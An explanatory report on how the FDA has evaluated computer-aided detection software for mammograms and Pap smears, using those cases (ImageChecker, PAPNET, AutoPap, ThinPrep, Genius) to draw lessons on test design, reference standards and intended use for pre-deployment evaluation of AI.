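# What the regulation of computer-aided detection devices teaches about evaluating AI before deployment

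## What computer-aided detection devices do and how the FDA reviews devices

Computer-aided detection (CAD) devices are programs that help people find or judge signs of disease in medical images or on microscope slides. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a CAD device. The FDA approved the first CAD device for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in 1998. By July 2025, the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,250 entries, 77% of them in radiology, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

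Developers of general-purpose AI, such as large language models that people can use for many tasks, run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests that help decide whether to release a model and under what safeguards. People compare these evaluations with device review because the FDA has spent three decades using test results to decide whether software may be sold. The comparison is strained because a CAD device has one stated purpose, while generative models, as Sandalow and colleagues note, have many potential applications and outputs that vary.

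### From image to mark

A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, two of each breast. A radiologist searches them for anything that might be cancer and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Software that helps with this search is called CADe, for computer-assisted detection. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, describes the stages of a CADe algorithm. The software processes the image, for example by filtering out noise and separating the organ from its surroundings. It then computes features, which are numbers that describe a region, such as its size or shape. A classifier combines the features into a rating of how suspicious the region is. The classifier can be as simple as a cutoff on one feature or as complex as a neural network.

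At this point the software has a list of candidate regions, each with a score, and most of them are harmless. On the radiologist's screen, it marks only the regions that score above a cut-off.

Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, counted the marks on 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read with a later version of ImageChecker, the product the FDA approved in 1998. The hospital had left the software on its default setting, which favoured sensitivity for microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and was more balanced for masses. The average mammogram had 2.8 marks, 22% had none, and one had 17. Each additional mark lengthened the reading by about 4%, or roughly five seconds on a two-minute reading, so the radiologists do not seem to have ignored the marks.

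Radiologists had good reason to dismiss most of the marks these devices made. Fewer than one screened woman in a hundred has cancer, so nearly all marks fall on healthy tissue. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks they saw.

Devices also differ in when the radiologist sees the marks. Under the 1998 approval, ImageChecker showed its marks only after the radiologist had finished an initial reading, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, so the software served as a check for oversights. Newer products often show their findings during the reading. Genius AI Detection 2.0, for instance, analyses exams from tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The clearance documents, republished by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, describe a program that uses deep learning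 networks to mark, outline and score each suspicious lesion, and the physician confirms or dismisses these findings while reading the exam. The program also gives the whole case a score, equal to its highest lesion score. Both scores run up to 100, but the manufacturer, Hologic (2024), warns that neither is a probability of cancer. A case that scores 0 may still contain a cancer, and the physician has to review it like any other.

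### Detection, diagnosis and triage

A CADe device marks the location of a suspected lesion, while a CADx device (the x stands for diagnosis) characterises a finding, for example by estimating how likely a lump is to be malignant. This difference changes what a test has to measure. A detection test needs images in which the software must find the lesion unaided, and it has to count the false marks elsewhere. A diagnosis test can start from lesions that a radiologist has already picked out and check whether the software's scores separate the malignant from the benign. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency insisted on this point in April 2026, when a petitioner wanted it to exempt several types of CAD device from review. Some products, including Genius AI Detection 2.0, do both jobs, and the FDA has a separate category for them, CADe/x.

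Computer-aided triage (CADt) devices analyse images as they arrive from the scanner and notify clinicians of urgent ones, so that patients with suspected emergencies do not wait behind routine cases. The FDA cleared one such product, Annalise Enterprise, in March 2026. Under US federal regulations, a CADt device may not point to a location in the original image or remove any case from the reading queue.

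That last limit separates software that advises radiologists from software that replaces them. If a CADt device overlooks an emergency, the scan keeps its place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, so the patient is no worse off than without the software unless false alarms have pushed other cases ahead. If software instead cleared some scans as normal without any human reading, nobody would catch its misses. The FDA guidance, which confusingly also calls such programs triage, advises their makers to contact the agency about what evidence they would need. None of the four radiology categories (CADe, CADx, CADt and CADe/x) covers them. Under the regulations for all four, a clinician reads the images and makes the decision.

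### Measuring accuracy

To measure accuracy, a tester needs the right answer for every case. The method that supplies it, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts, is called the reference standard. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) used follow-up, counting a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 12 months of the screen and before her next one. The data cover 458,175 screening exams in ordinary US practice. The study measured the accuracy of radiologists rather than a device, but the calculation is the same for both.

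| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 2,638 | 35,565 | 38,203 |
| Not recalled | 380 | 419,592 | 419,972 |
| Total | 3,018 | 455,157 | 458,175 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader catches (2,638 of 3,018, or 87.4%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader does not recall (419,592 of 455,157, or 92.2%). Positive predictive value is the share of recalled cases that turn out to be cancer (2,638 of 38,203, or only 6.9%). Prevalence is the share of all cases that have cancer (about 0.7%).

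The positive predictive value is low mostly because so few of the women screened have cancer. There are 150 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than true ones. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of disease than a clinic sees, which makes their results easy to misread. In the 2025 test of Genius AI Detection 2.0, 200 of 1,475 women had cancer, or nearly 14%. On a set with that share of cancers, a reader with the sensitivity and specificity in the table would have a positive predictive value of about 64%, compared with 6.9% in practice, with no difference in skill.

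Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily the reader recalls patients. Suppose the radiologists in the table had recalled women on slighter suspicion, raising sensitivity to 92% and lowering specificity to 88% (both figures are invented for illustration). They would have found 139 more cancers and recalled about 19,000 more healthy women, or about 137 for each additional cancer. If they had instead required stronger suspicion, they would have recalled fewer healthy women and missed more cancers. Whether finding more cancers justifies the extra recalls depends on the harm from a late diagnosis and the harm from a needless biopsy, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

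Software decides what to flag by applying a cut-off to a score, and the pair of error rates at a given cut-off is called an operating point. CADe devices can place several marks on one case, so testers usually report false marks per case instead of specificity. In the experiment described in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the researchers adjusted the cut-offs until the software marked about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those settings, it also placed an average of 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per four-film case. If users can choose among several operating points, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer report performance at each one.

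The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the operating points at once by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC averages over every cut-off, a device can have an excellent AUC and still do badly at the cut-off its users get.

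### Classes and routes to market

A device's risk class determines how much of this a company must measure and what it must compare the results with. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. For these, the FDA relies on general controls, which apply to every device and include registration, manufacturing standards and truthful labelling. Most class I products need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI products. Class III covers devices that sustain life or pose significant risk. An applicant must also state the device's intended use (its general purpose) and the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA judges the evidence against that statement.

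Three routes lead through premarket review.

| Route | Devices | What the applicant must show | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Reasonable assurance that this product is safe and effective, with robust clinical evidence | None with an earlier product; the device stands on its own evidence |
| De Novo classification | A new kind of device of low or moderate risk | That general controls, or general and special controls together, are enough to assure safety and effectiveness | None with an earlier product, because no suitable one exists |
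| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II | The same intended use as an earlier device, equal safety and effectiveness, and no different questions about either | A device already legally on the market, known as the predicate |

ImageChecker came to market through premarket approval (PMA). The FDA moved it and similar products into class II with the order *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), and a new mammography CADe device can now use the 510(k) route.

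A new kind of device falls into class III by default, however modest its risk. The FDA can instead use a De Novo decision to allow the device onto the market and create a class II category for it. Later applicants can enter that category through a 510(k), using the first device as their predicate. The CADx category for suspected cancers began with a De Novo decision.

Each such category comes with special controls, which are written requirements for every device in it. The eCFR's list for CADx starts with a detailed description of the algorithm and a test protocol fixed in advance. The manufacturer must then show that the device improves readers' performance in the population it is meant for. The test set needs enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different scanners, to estimate performance in each. The label must summarise the results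 and warn of situations in which the device may fail. For CADt, the manufacturer must mainly show effective triage, for example a shorter wait before a clinician opens an urgent scan. The regulations set no minimum figure for either category, so the FDA's reviewers have to judge how much improvement is enough.

The 510(k) is by far the most used route for this kind of software. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared through it in 2025 alone. The Genius AI Detection 2.0 file from that year shows what substantial equivalence, the legal test for a 510(k), can involve. Hologic wanted to sell the program for use with a new mammography machine. The predicate was the same program on Hologic's older machines, which the FDA had cleared in 2022. The company ran the software on images from both the new and the old equipment and compared the AUCs. They differed by 0.0017,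 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.020, well inside the study's 5% margin for calling the new result no worse. According to the summary by Innolitics, the submission did not include a study in which radiologists read cases with and without the software. The FDA found the two versions substantially equivalent 279 days after Hologic applied.

This seems a reasonable amount of evidence for a change of scanner. But the 2025 study could show only that the software worked about as well on the new images as on the old ones. The new clearance relied on the earlier ones to address whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers.

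## How intended use decided the evidence for automated Pap smear readers

Three years before it approved ImageChecker for mammograms, the FDA approved two machines that look for abnormal cells in Pap smears. Both rechecked slides that a person had already read as normal. NeoPath, which made one of the machines, then asked the FDA to let it declare some slides normal without a person looking at them, and the FDA's advisers told the company it needed better evidence.

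For a Pap test, a clinician scrapes cells from a woman's cervix and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a specialist in recognising abnormal cells, then searches the slide under a microscope. According to FDA Consumer (1996), the agency's magazine, a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, of which as few as a dozen may be abnormal, and a cytotechnologist may examine nearly 100 slides a day. Suspicious slides go to a pathologist. Results range from normal through borderline ("atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASCUS) to low-grade lesions, high-grade lesions and cancer. Most low-grade lesions disappear without treatment. High-grade lesions can turn into cancer over 10 or 15 years, so a laboratory that misses one may still find it in time on a later test.

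Estimates of how often laboratories missed something varied a lot. In August 1995 The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* put the figure at about 30%. A review for the US government by McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999), *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, put the sensitivity of the Pap test at only 51%, meaning it missed about half of all cases. The review relied on the few studies that avoided what it calls workup bias, which occurs when doctors examine only the women whose smears look abnormal. Nobody then counts the women whose disease the smear missed, so the test seems better than it is.

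Some of these misses happen because the abnormal cells never reached the slide, so no human or machine reader can detect them. To catch other misses, federal rules required laboratories to reread 10% of the slides they had read as normal. When a laboratory picks that 10% at random, even a perfect second reader finds only about a tenth of the reading mistakes.

### The FDA's requirements in 1994

In July 1994 the FDA issued *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices*, nonbinding guidance on the evidence it wanted from manufacturers. Its opening point was that small differences in a device's performance could have major consequences, because US laboratories read more than 50 million Pap tests a year and diagnosed about 2 million as abnormal.

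One percentage point of sensitivity on 2 million abnormal slides is 20,000 slides a year. The true figure was probably higher, because the 2 million included only the slides that laboratories caught. If laboratories missed 30% of abnormal slides, there were about 2.9 million, and one point was 29,000 slides. This ignores false alarms among the 2 million, which would lower the figure. A point of specificity affected far more women, because about 48 million tests a year came back normal and one percent of those is 480,000 women with a false alarm.

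The FDA asked manufacturers to compare the device's results with an independent measure of the truth, and ranked the options by their strength as evidence:

1. Clinical outcome, meaning what eventually happened to the woman. The FDA called this the gold standard, but it takes years of follow-up.
2. Biopsy of the cervix. A biopsy can miss the diseased spot, and it is impractical to take one from large numbers of women whose smears look normal.
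3. Colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument and samples any suspicious areas. If the doctor takes new cells, there has to be a gap of four to six weeks after the previous smear so that the surface can regrow.
4. A second reading of the same slide by experts, which the FDA called a surrogate.

The surrogate, the narrowest of the four endpoints, can show whether the device found what was on the slide but not whether the woman was ill. The FDA accepted it for machines that read ordinary smears, provided the experts did not know the earlier results. It warned that "novel and unproven devices" might need stronger evidence, possibly including effects on illness and death. In general, the endpoint had to support the intended use, and manufacturers had to say whether the device was for initial diagnosis, confirmation, screening or monitoring.

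A laboratory's archive already contains smears from women who later developed cancer, so a company that studies old slides can collect hundreds of interesting cases without waiting for them to occur. The FDA allowed such retrospective studies for machines that read ordinary smears but said it would treat them only as feasibility studies. For new kinds of slide, it preferred studies that included every patient from a set period, and it complained that sponsors frequently failed to do this. Slides picked from an archive can have a different mix of cases from the one a laboratory normally sees.

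Most of the other requirements guarded against bias by the people running the study. Each reader had to work without knowing the other readers' results or those of the competing method, and the study team could not break the blinding code until it had recorded all the data. The experts had to write down their own diagnoses before discussing them to reach consensus. Testing had to take place at three to five sites in different regions, only one of which could be the manufacturer's own, and each site needed enough slides for a separate analysis. The company had to test the final production model, and it was supposed to show the FDA its protocol before starting. According to the FDA, submissions failed most often because the protocol was poorly planned.

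The document set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The benchmark for most studies was ordinary manual reading, and the default statistical test checked whether the new and old methods sorted the same proportions of slides into normal, borderline and low-grade-or-worse. For "black box" devices, which leave little or no room for a person to intervene, the FDA might also want proof that the software would perform reasonably on the full range of slides it was likely to process.

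### PAPNET and the case for a second look

Neuromedical Systems applied for approval of its PAPNET system two months later, in September 1994. PAPNET worked only on slides that a cytotechnologist had already read as normal. A neural network trained on example images picked the 128 cells or clusters on each slide most likely to be abnormal. A cytotechnologist then looked at enlarged colour pictures of these and decided whether to re-examine the slide under the microscope. A person therefore made both the original diagnosis and any change to it.

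The company said its application included an 18-month trial with 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients at ten laboratories, according to *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*, an item in The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter on medical devices. When the FDA's advisory panel met in August 1995, The Spokesman-Review reported that PAPNET had caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears, or 97%, in a test on 1,247 smears. If laboratories had already recognised those smears as abnormal, though, they were probably easier than the ones PAPNET was meant to find, which a trained person had looked at and missed.

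The other result was closer to the intended use. *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (Koss, Sherman and colleagues, 1997) later reported a study with the same number of women and the same main finding. The researchers found 228 women with biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesions or invasive cancer in the files of ten laboratories, and retrieved 487 older smears from these women that the laboratories had read as normal. With PAPNET, reviewers found missed abnormalities in the smears of 72 women (31.6%, 95% confidence interval 25% to 38%). Without the debatable borderline category, the number fell to 44 women (19.3%).

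A company scientist told the panel that PAPNET could have led to a diagnosis at least a year earlier for 92% of the misdiagnosed women. That assumes a cytotechnologist doing routine work would have recognised the same cells, and that the woman's doctor would have acted on the report. Reviewers who know they are looking for missed cancers may search harder than a cytotechnologist would in routine work. The 228 women also did not represent a laboratory's normal workload, because all of them turned out to have serious disease.

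For comparison, Koss and colleagues ran 9,666 other smears through PAPNET, all of which the laboratories had read as normal. They found low-grade or worse lesions in 127, about one in 76. They calculated that this raised the detection of such lesions by 25% and made quality-control rereading 5.1 times as productive, but they measured both gains against past performance at several of the laboratories. The abstract describes no group of slides that people reread with equal care but without PAPNET, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the software rather than the second look.

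The panel voted unanimously for approval but stressed that doctors should use PAPNET only to check existing diagnoses. The FDA approved it on November 8, 1995. This intended use limited the harm that PAPNET could do, so the approval was less lenient than it may look given the agency's view of retrospective studies. If PAPNET failed to pick out the abnormal cells on a slide, the woman kept the normal result she would have received anyway. The main risks were wasted money and false alarms. This reasoning depends on the first reader staying as careful as before, and a cytotechnologist who expects a computer to catch mistakes might become less careful.

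Pathologists at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington, led by Timothy O'Leary, then tried PAPNET on 5,478 smears from 1994 and 1995 that the institute's staff had read as normal or benign. Chang and Blank summarise the results in *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*. After looking at the PAPNET images, reviewers cleared 71% of the smears without returning to the microscope. They pulled 1,166 slides because the images showed no cells from the inner cervix, which a good sample should include, though 22% of these slides did contain them. They pulled another 448 for other reasons, such as possible abnormal cells. They found 11 slides with abnormal cells that the first reading had missed, but none of the 11 had a premalignant lesion.

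If the institute's slides had been like the control slides in the company's ten-laboratory study, reviewers would have found about 72 lesions that were low-grade or worse, but they found none. The institute's first readings may have been unusually good, its patients may have been healthier, or its pathologists may have been less likely to call a doubtful cell a lesion. In any of these cases, the benefit of a rechecking device would depend heavily on who did the first check.

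A full manual rereading took three times as long as rescreening with PAPNET. But at the price Chang and Blank give, $40 a slide, the institute would have paid about $20,000 for each of the 11 abnormal slides. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) reports that O'Leary's team concluded PAPNET found "a few more cases" than manual rescreening "but at a relatively high cost". These findings didn't contradict the FDA's decision, because price was a matter for laboratories and insurers.

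### AutoPap and the unread slides

NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC started with a similar job. It measured hundreds of features of each cell, such as size, shape and texture, and used them to rank the slides that cytotechnologists had called normal. The laboratory then manually reread the top 10% to 20% instead of a random sample. In a study of more than 4,000 slides that FDA Consumer describes, rereading a random 10% caught about one in ten of the missed abnormalities, while rereading the 10% that AutoPap ranked highest caught up to half. If the ranking were worthless, the laboratory would do roughly as well as it would with a random sample. The FDA received the application in February 1995 and approved it that September.

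In June 1996 NeoPath applied to use AutoPap for primary screening. AutoPap would now scan each slide first and set aside the lowest-ranked quarter as normal, with no human reading. The FDA's database lists this application as a labelling change, according to the copy in beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, but the new use made ranking errors much more serious for the women being tested. When AutoPap was used for quality control, a poor ranking meant that a second reading went to the wrong slide. In primary screening, a woman with a high-grade lesion could get a normal result from a slide nobody had looked at, and she would probably not find out until her next test.

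The advisory panel met in September 1996 and recommended against approval. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported that the panel asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional review. Evidence that AutoPap could find mistakes among slides judged normal did not show whether it could be trusted to leave slides unread. A device that finds half of the missed abnormalities is a very good quality-control tool, but it still misses the other half.

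NeoPath ran the new study on more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes the design. Laboratories collected slides as they came in and processed each one in two ways. In the conventional arm, a cytotechnologist screened every slide and the laboratory reread a random 10%. In the other arm, AutoPap ranked the slides, and the laboratory filed about 25% as normal. Cytotechnologists screened the remaining 75% while able to see AutoPap's ranking score, and the laboratory reread the highest-ranked slides, about 15%. When the two arms disagreed about a slide, a further review determined the right answer.

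The AutoPap arm was better at identifying abnormal slides at both the borderline and low-grade levels, and it had better specificity. The two arms were equivalent at identifying slides that were unsatisfactory for diagnosis.

This was a fair test of the intended use because it compared two complete ways of running a laboratory, but it did not separately measure the effect of leaving slides unread. The AutoPap arm left a quarter of the slides unread and also gave high-ranked slides a targeted second reading, so extra detections among the high-ranked slides could have outweighed some misses among the unread ones. A laboratory that adopted only one of these practices could not have relied on the result.

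The review process also missed any abnormal slide that both arms called normal, because nobody checked those slides. This matters more for estimating how many cases each arm missed than for deciding which arm was better. McCrory and colleagues advised researchers to avoid this kind of analysis. They wanted studies of AutoPap primary screening to include colposcopy or biopsy results from a random sample of women with normal tests. They also thought the evidence for the earlier approvals, including PAPNET's, showed better sensitivity but left the effect on specificity unclear.

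The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported that the panel voted 8–0 in January 1998 to recommend approval with conditions. The FDA approved the new use on May 5, 1998, 23 months after NeoPath applied, compared with seven months for the quality-control use.

The approval statement kept both parts of the arrangement NeoPath had tested. AutoPap could identify up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second manual reading. For a laboratory with 100,000 slides a year, this meant roughly 90,000 human readings, compared with about 110,000 under the conventional system. The approval covered only conventionally prepared smears and excluded slides the laboratory had designated as high-risk. The high-risk exclusion seems sensible, because the more disease there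 is in a group of women, the more of it will be on slides that nobody reads.

### ThinPrep Imaging and Genius Cervical AI

Later systems mostly took a middle course, in which a person looks at every slide but may see only the parts the software selects. The ThinPrep Imaging System, from Cytyc, scans a slide and picks 22 fields of view, which a cytotechnologist examines through an automated microscope. If any of them looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist has to go through the whole slide, about 120 fields. Otherwise the review ends there. The system therefore does most of the searching, and the cytotechnologist can miss an abnormal cell outside the 22 fields if nothing inside them looks abnormal.

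The number 22 came from a small experiment described in the FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics republished as *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*. Two cytotechnologists read 208 slides in full and then again with different numbers of fields. One of them missed two of 18 abnormal cases with 20 fields and five with 25. More fields should not make a reader worse, so much of the difference was probably chance or inconsistency between readings. Cytyc settled on 20 and added two fields for clusters of cells.

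The main trial was far larger. Four laboratories entered 10,742 women from their routine and follow-up work, and the analysis covered 9,550. The same cytotechnologist read each slide twice, first manually and then with the imager, without seeing the earlier result. Cytyc's product label, *Imaging System*, gives the gap between readings as 48 days, so a reader was unlikely to remember any but the most unusual slides.

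A panel of three pathologists reviewed every slide on which the two readings disagreed or were both abnormal. They also reviewed a random 5% of the slides that were normal on both readings, which partly fixed the blind spot in the AutoPap study. Three of these 428 slides were actually borderline. Scaled up to all 8,550 such slides, that suggests both methods missed about 60 abnormalities.

With the imager, sensitivity for borderline-or-worse slides rose from 75.6% to 82.0% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 2.6 to 10.0 points). Sensitivity for low-grade-or-worse slides did not really change, and an apparent gain of 5.8 points for high-grade-or-worse slides could have been chance. Even a trial of this size was too small to detect the one-point differences that would affect tens of thousands of slides a year. Its margin of error for borderline-or-worse slides was about plus or minus 3.7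 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, cutting it to one point would have taken nearly 14 times as many abnormal slides.

The trial also found only one squamous cell cancer, so Cytyc ran a separate test on 33 slides from women with confirmed cancer. On all 33, the 22 fields included cells abnormal enough to trigger a full review. Cytyc changed the hardware and software after the main trial, then ran another study with 537 usable cases to check that the modified system still performed at least as well as manual reading. The FDA approved the system in June 2003 without convening its advisory panel, on the grounds that the panel had already reviewed much the same kind of information.

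Hologic now holds the ThinPrep approval and also makes Genius Cervical AI, which does a similar job with newer technology. A convolutional neural network analyses a digital scan of the slide and selects 30 cells or clusters for a gallery, with up to 30 more available on request. The cytotechnologist must review the whole gallery, can zoom in anywhere on the scan, and should go back to the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain. Hologic locked the algorithm, so it does not learn from new cases after release. The evidence is in the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*.

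| | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius Cervical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Route and class | PMA, class III | De Novo, class II |
| Slides in main trial | 10,742 from laboratories' ordinary intake | 1,994 chosen to include set numbers of each diagnosis |
| Readings of each slide with each method | One | Three, by separate teams |
| Slides that experts reviewed | Disagreements, agreed abnormal slides and 5% of agreed normal slides | All |
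| High-grade-or-worse slides | 139 | 286 |
| Sensitivity for these, manual and with device | 74.1% and 79.9% | 74.0% and 81.5% |
| Specificity at the same level, manual and with device | 99.4% and 99.6% | 97.2% and 94.8% |

Hologic's trial used less than a fifth as many slides but included twice as many serious cases, because it selected slides with known diagnoses instead of waiting for cases to turn up. It also had a better reference standard, with three expert teams reviewing every slide. But its mix of cases was unrealistic. Nearly half the slides were abnormal, so the trial could not directly show how many false alarms a laboratory would get for each real case, or how readers would behave during a long run of normal slides. This design closely resembles what the FDA would have accepted only as a feasibility study in 1994. By the time of Genius, though, Hologic could compare it with an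 established system, the ThinPrep Imaging System, on every slide in the trial. Genius was 3.6 points more sensitive than that system for high-grade-or-worse slides and 1.7 points less specific.

Results differed widely between laboratories, which the combined figures don't show. Compared with manual reading, the change in sensitivity for high-grade-or-worse slides ranged from a loss of 10.0 points at one site to a gain of 29.4 at another. At the second site, manual readers had caught only 54.4% of these cases. Without that site, sensitivity would have been 80.1% for manual reading and 80.7% with Genius, a difference of four readings out of 654. Genius seems to have helped most where manual reading was weakest, and a laboratory with good readers has little reason, based on the approval evidence, to expect the average improvement. The evidence on this type of software remains mixed. In a Dutch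 cost-effectiveness study, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) describe its performance as equal to manual screening, with varying results.

Genius also produced more false alarms. For borderline-or-worse slides, it raised sensitivity by 1.6 points, which could have been chance, and lowered specificity by 1.3 points. At the volumes the FDA gave in 1994, that would mean roughly 31,000 to 44,000 more abnormal slides caught each year and 600,000 more women with a false alarm. Sensitivity for cancer was 66.7% with both methods, although there were only 32 cancer slides. The FDA decided that the benefit of finding extra lesions outweighed the harm of unnecessary colposcopies and biopsies, provided that laboratories trained their staff and followed the label. Its decision also opened the 510(k) route to similar systems.

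## How radiology aids are tested with images and human readers

A program that marks mammograms helps a woman only if it marks a cancer that her radiologist overlooked and the radiologist then changes the decision. Accurate marks are not enough, and manufacturers usually run two kinds of test. A standalone test compares the software's marks with the right answers, without a human reader. A reader study compares how well clinicians read the same images with and without the software. The published evidence for ImageChecker comes mostly from standalone tests.

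### The evidence for ImageChecker

R2 Technology applied to the FDA for approval of its ImageChecker device in December 1997. An advisory panel endorsed the device, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, and the FDA approved it in June 1998. The FDA (1998) reported that the company's studies had covered more than 40,000 mammograms and that ImageChecker had raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in every 100 to almost 88.

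That result may not come from a reader study, though it sounds like one. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) reported figures that fit it closely. The researchers collected mammograms on which 13 facilities had detected 1,083 cancers, and in 427 cases they also obtained the woman's previous screening mammogram. The cancer was visible in retrospect on 286 of these older films. Panels of radiologists reviewed the films blind and judged that 115 should have led to a recall. The software correctly marked 89 of the 115, or 77%.

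The FDA estimated that screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found, and that radiologists had overlooked about half of those 20. If ImageChecker marks 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and radiologists act on all those marks, the total rises from 80 to 87.7. So "almost 88" was probably a projection from a standalone test, and it assumed that no radiologist would dismiss a correct mark. But radiologists dismiss nearly all the marks they see, and a mark on a subtle cancer can look much like the rest.

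The 77% also had a margin of error of about eight points either way, because it was based on only 115 films. All 427 women had cancers that a later screening mammogram caught, so the test provided little evidence about cancers that grow quickly and cause symptoms between screenings.

The researchers observed radiologists at work, but only to see whether the software caused more recalls. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed it and 7.6% afterwards, a difference that could have been chance. This is reassuring about false alarms, but recall would also have stayed flat if the radiologists had ignored the software's marks. The comparison also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

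The approval was still defensible because the marks only supplemented a complete human reading. PAPNET's approval was defensible for much the same reason. The agency also wanted more data, and in February 1999 it approved the protocol for a post-approval study, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*.

### Cases and right answers

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2012), which followed a 2009 draft, advised manufacturers on how to test CADe devices with human readers for both PMA and 510(k) applications. The current edition, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), covers only 510(k)s but keeps most of the earlier advice. Neither edition is binding. The FDA encourages companies to submit their protocols for comment before they start testing.

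The M-Vu Algorithm Engine, made by the Texas company VuCOMP, is an example of a device tested this way. It marked possible cancers on digitised film mammograms, and the FDA approved it in January 2012, between the draft and the final guidance. Innolitics' *M-VU ALGORITHM ENGINE* includes the FDA's summary of the evidence.

VuCOMP's study used 280 screening mammograms from 11 US sites, 140 with cancer and 140 without. No site could supply more than 10% of either group. A mammogram counted as positive if a biopsy confirmed cancer within the next 15 months. To count as negative, it needed 15 months without a cancer diagnosis on either side, plus a normal mammogram at least 11 months later.

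The follow-up matters because doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. Without it, a woman whose cancer everyone had missed would enter the study as a healthy case. If the software then marked her cancer, the study would count the mark as a false alarm.

For some conditions, the only available reference answer is the opinion of experts who look at the images. The FDA then wants to know how many experts took part, how qualified they were, what information they had and how the company combined their opinions. These experts can't also serve as readers in the study. The agency recommends that the confidence intervals also reflect disagreement among the experts, since a different panel might have given different answers.

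Companies can collect cases by taking every eligible patient from each site over a period, which makes it hard to leave out awkward ones. They may also add more patients with the disease, or add cases that clinicians find difficult, which the agency calls stress testing. They should not pick cases according to how well the device performs on them.

The test cases must also be separate from the ones the developers used to build the software. A classifier can learn peculiarities of its training images that have nothing to do with cancer, such as the look of one hospital's scanner. It will then do better on those images than on new ones. On more than 1,000 mammograms from VuCOMP's own test library, M-Vu had a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 36.9%. In a standalone study run by the University of North Carolina, these fell to 79.3% and 28.6%. Separate test cases are meant to reveal drops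 like this, though the university's cases may just have been harder.

### Testing the software alone

To score a standalone test, the company needs a rule for when a mark counts as a hit. The FDA's guidance on 510(k) submissions for CADe devices lists several common rules. For example, a mark might count if its centre falls inside the true outline of the lesion, or if the marked area and the lesion overlap enough.

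These rules can score the same outline differently. Suppose a lesion covers 1 square centimetre and the software draws a 10-square-centimetre outline that contains all of it. A rule that accepts any overlap counts this as a hit. Another rule divides the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. The result here is 10%, so a company that required 20% would count a miss. The agency therefore asks companies to choose the rule in advance and, where relevant, to show how the results change under stricter and looser versions.

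The main results are the share of lesions or patients that the software marks correctly and the average number of false marks per case. A free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots one against the other as the cut-off changes. The FDA wants false marks reported separately for patients with and without the disease, and results reported for important subgroups, such as small lesions.

A device's standalone accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help radiologists. M-Vu's specificity of 28.6% means it put at least one mark on about seven in ten healthy cases. Reading without M-Vu, the radiologists in VuCOMP's reader study were far more accurate than the program, with a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 64.9%. M-Vu could still help them if it marked some of the cancers they missed and they could recognise most of its false marks. A more accurate program would not help them find more cancers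 if it marked only the ones they already found.

For this reason the FDA generally expects a reader study for a new CADe device, but a company may be able to skip it by testing the new device and its predicate on the same cases. The new device must have higher sensitivity or fewer false marks, and be no worse on the other measure. The two devices must also mark reasonably similar places, because programs with identical error rates can still draw a radiologist's attention to different structures. This exception mostly suits companies updating their own products, since they rarely have access to a competitor's software.

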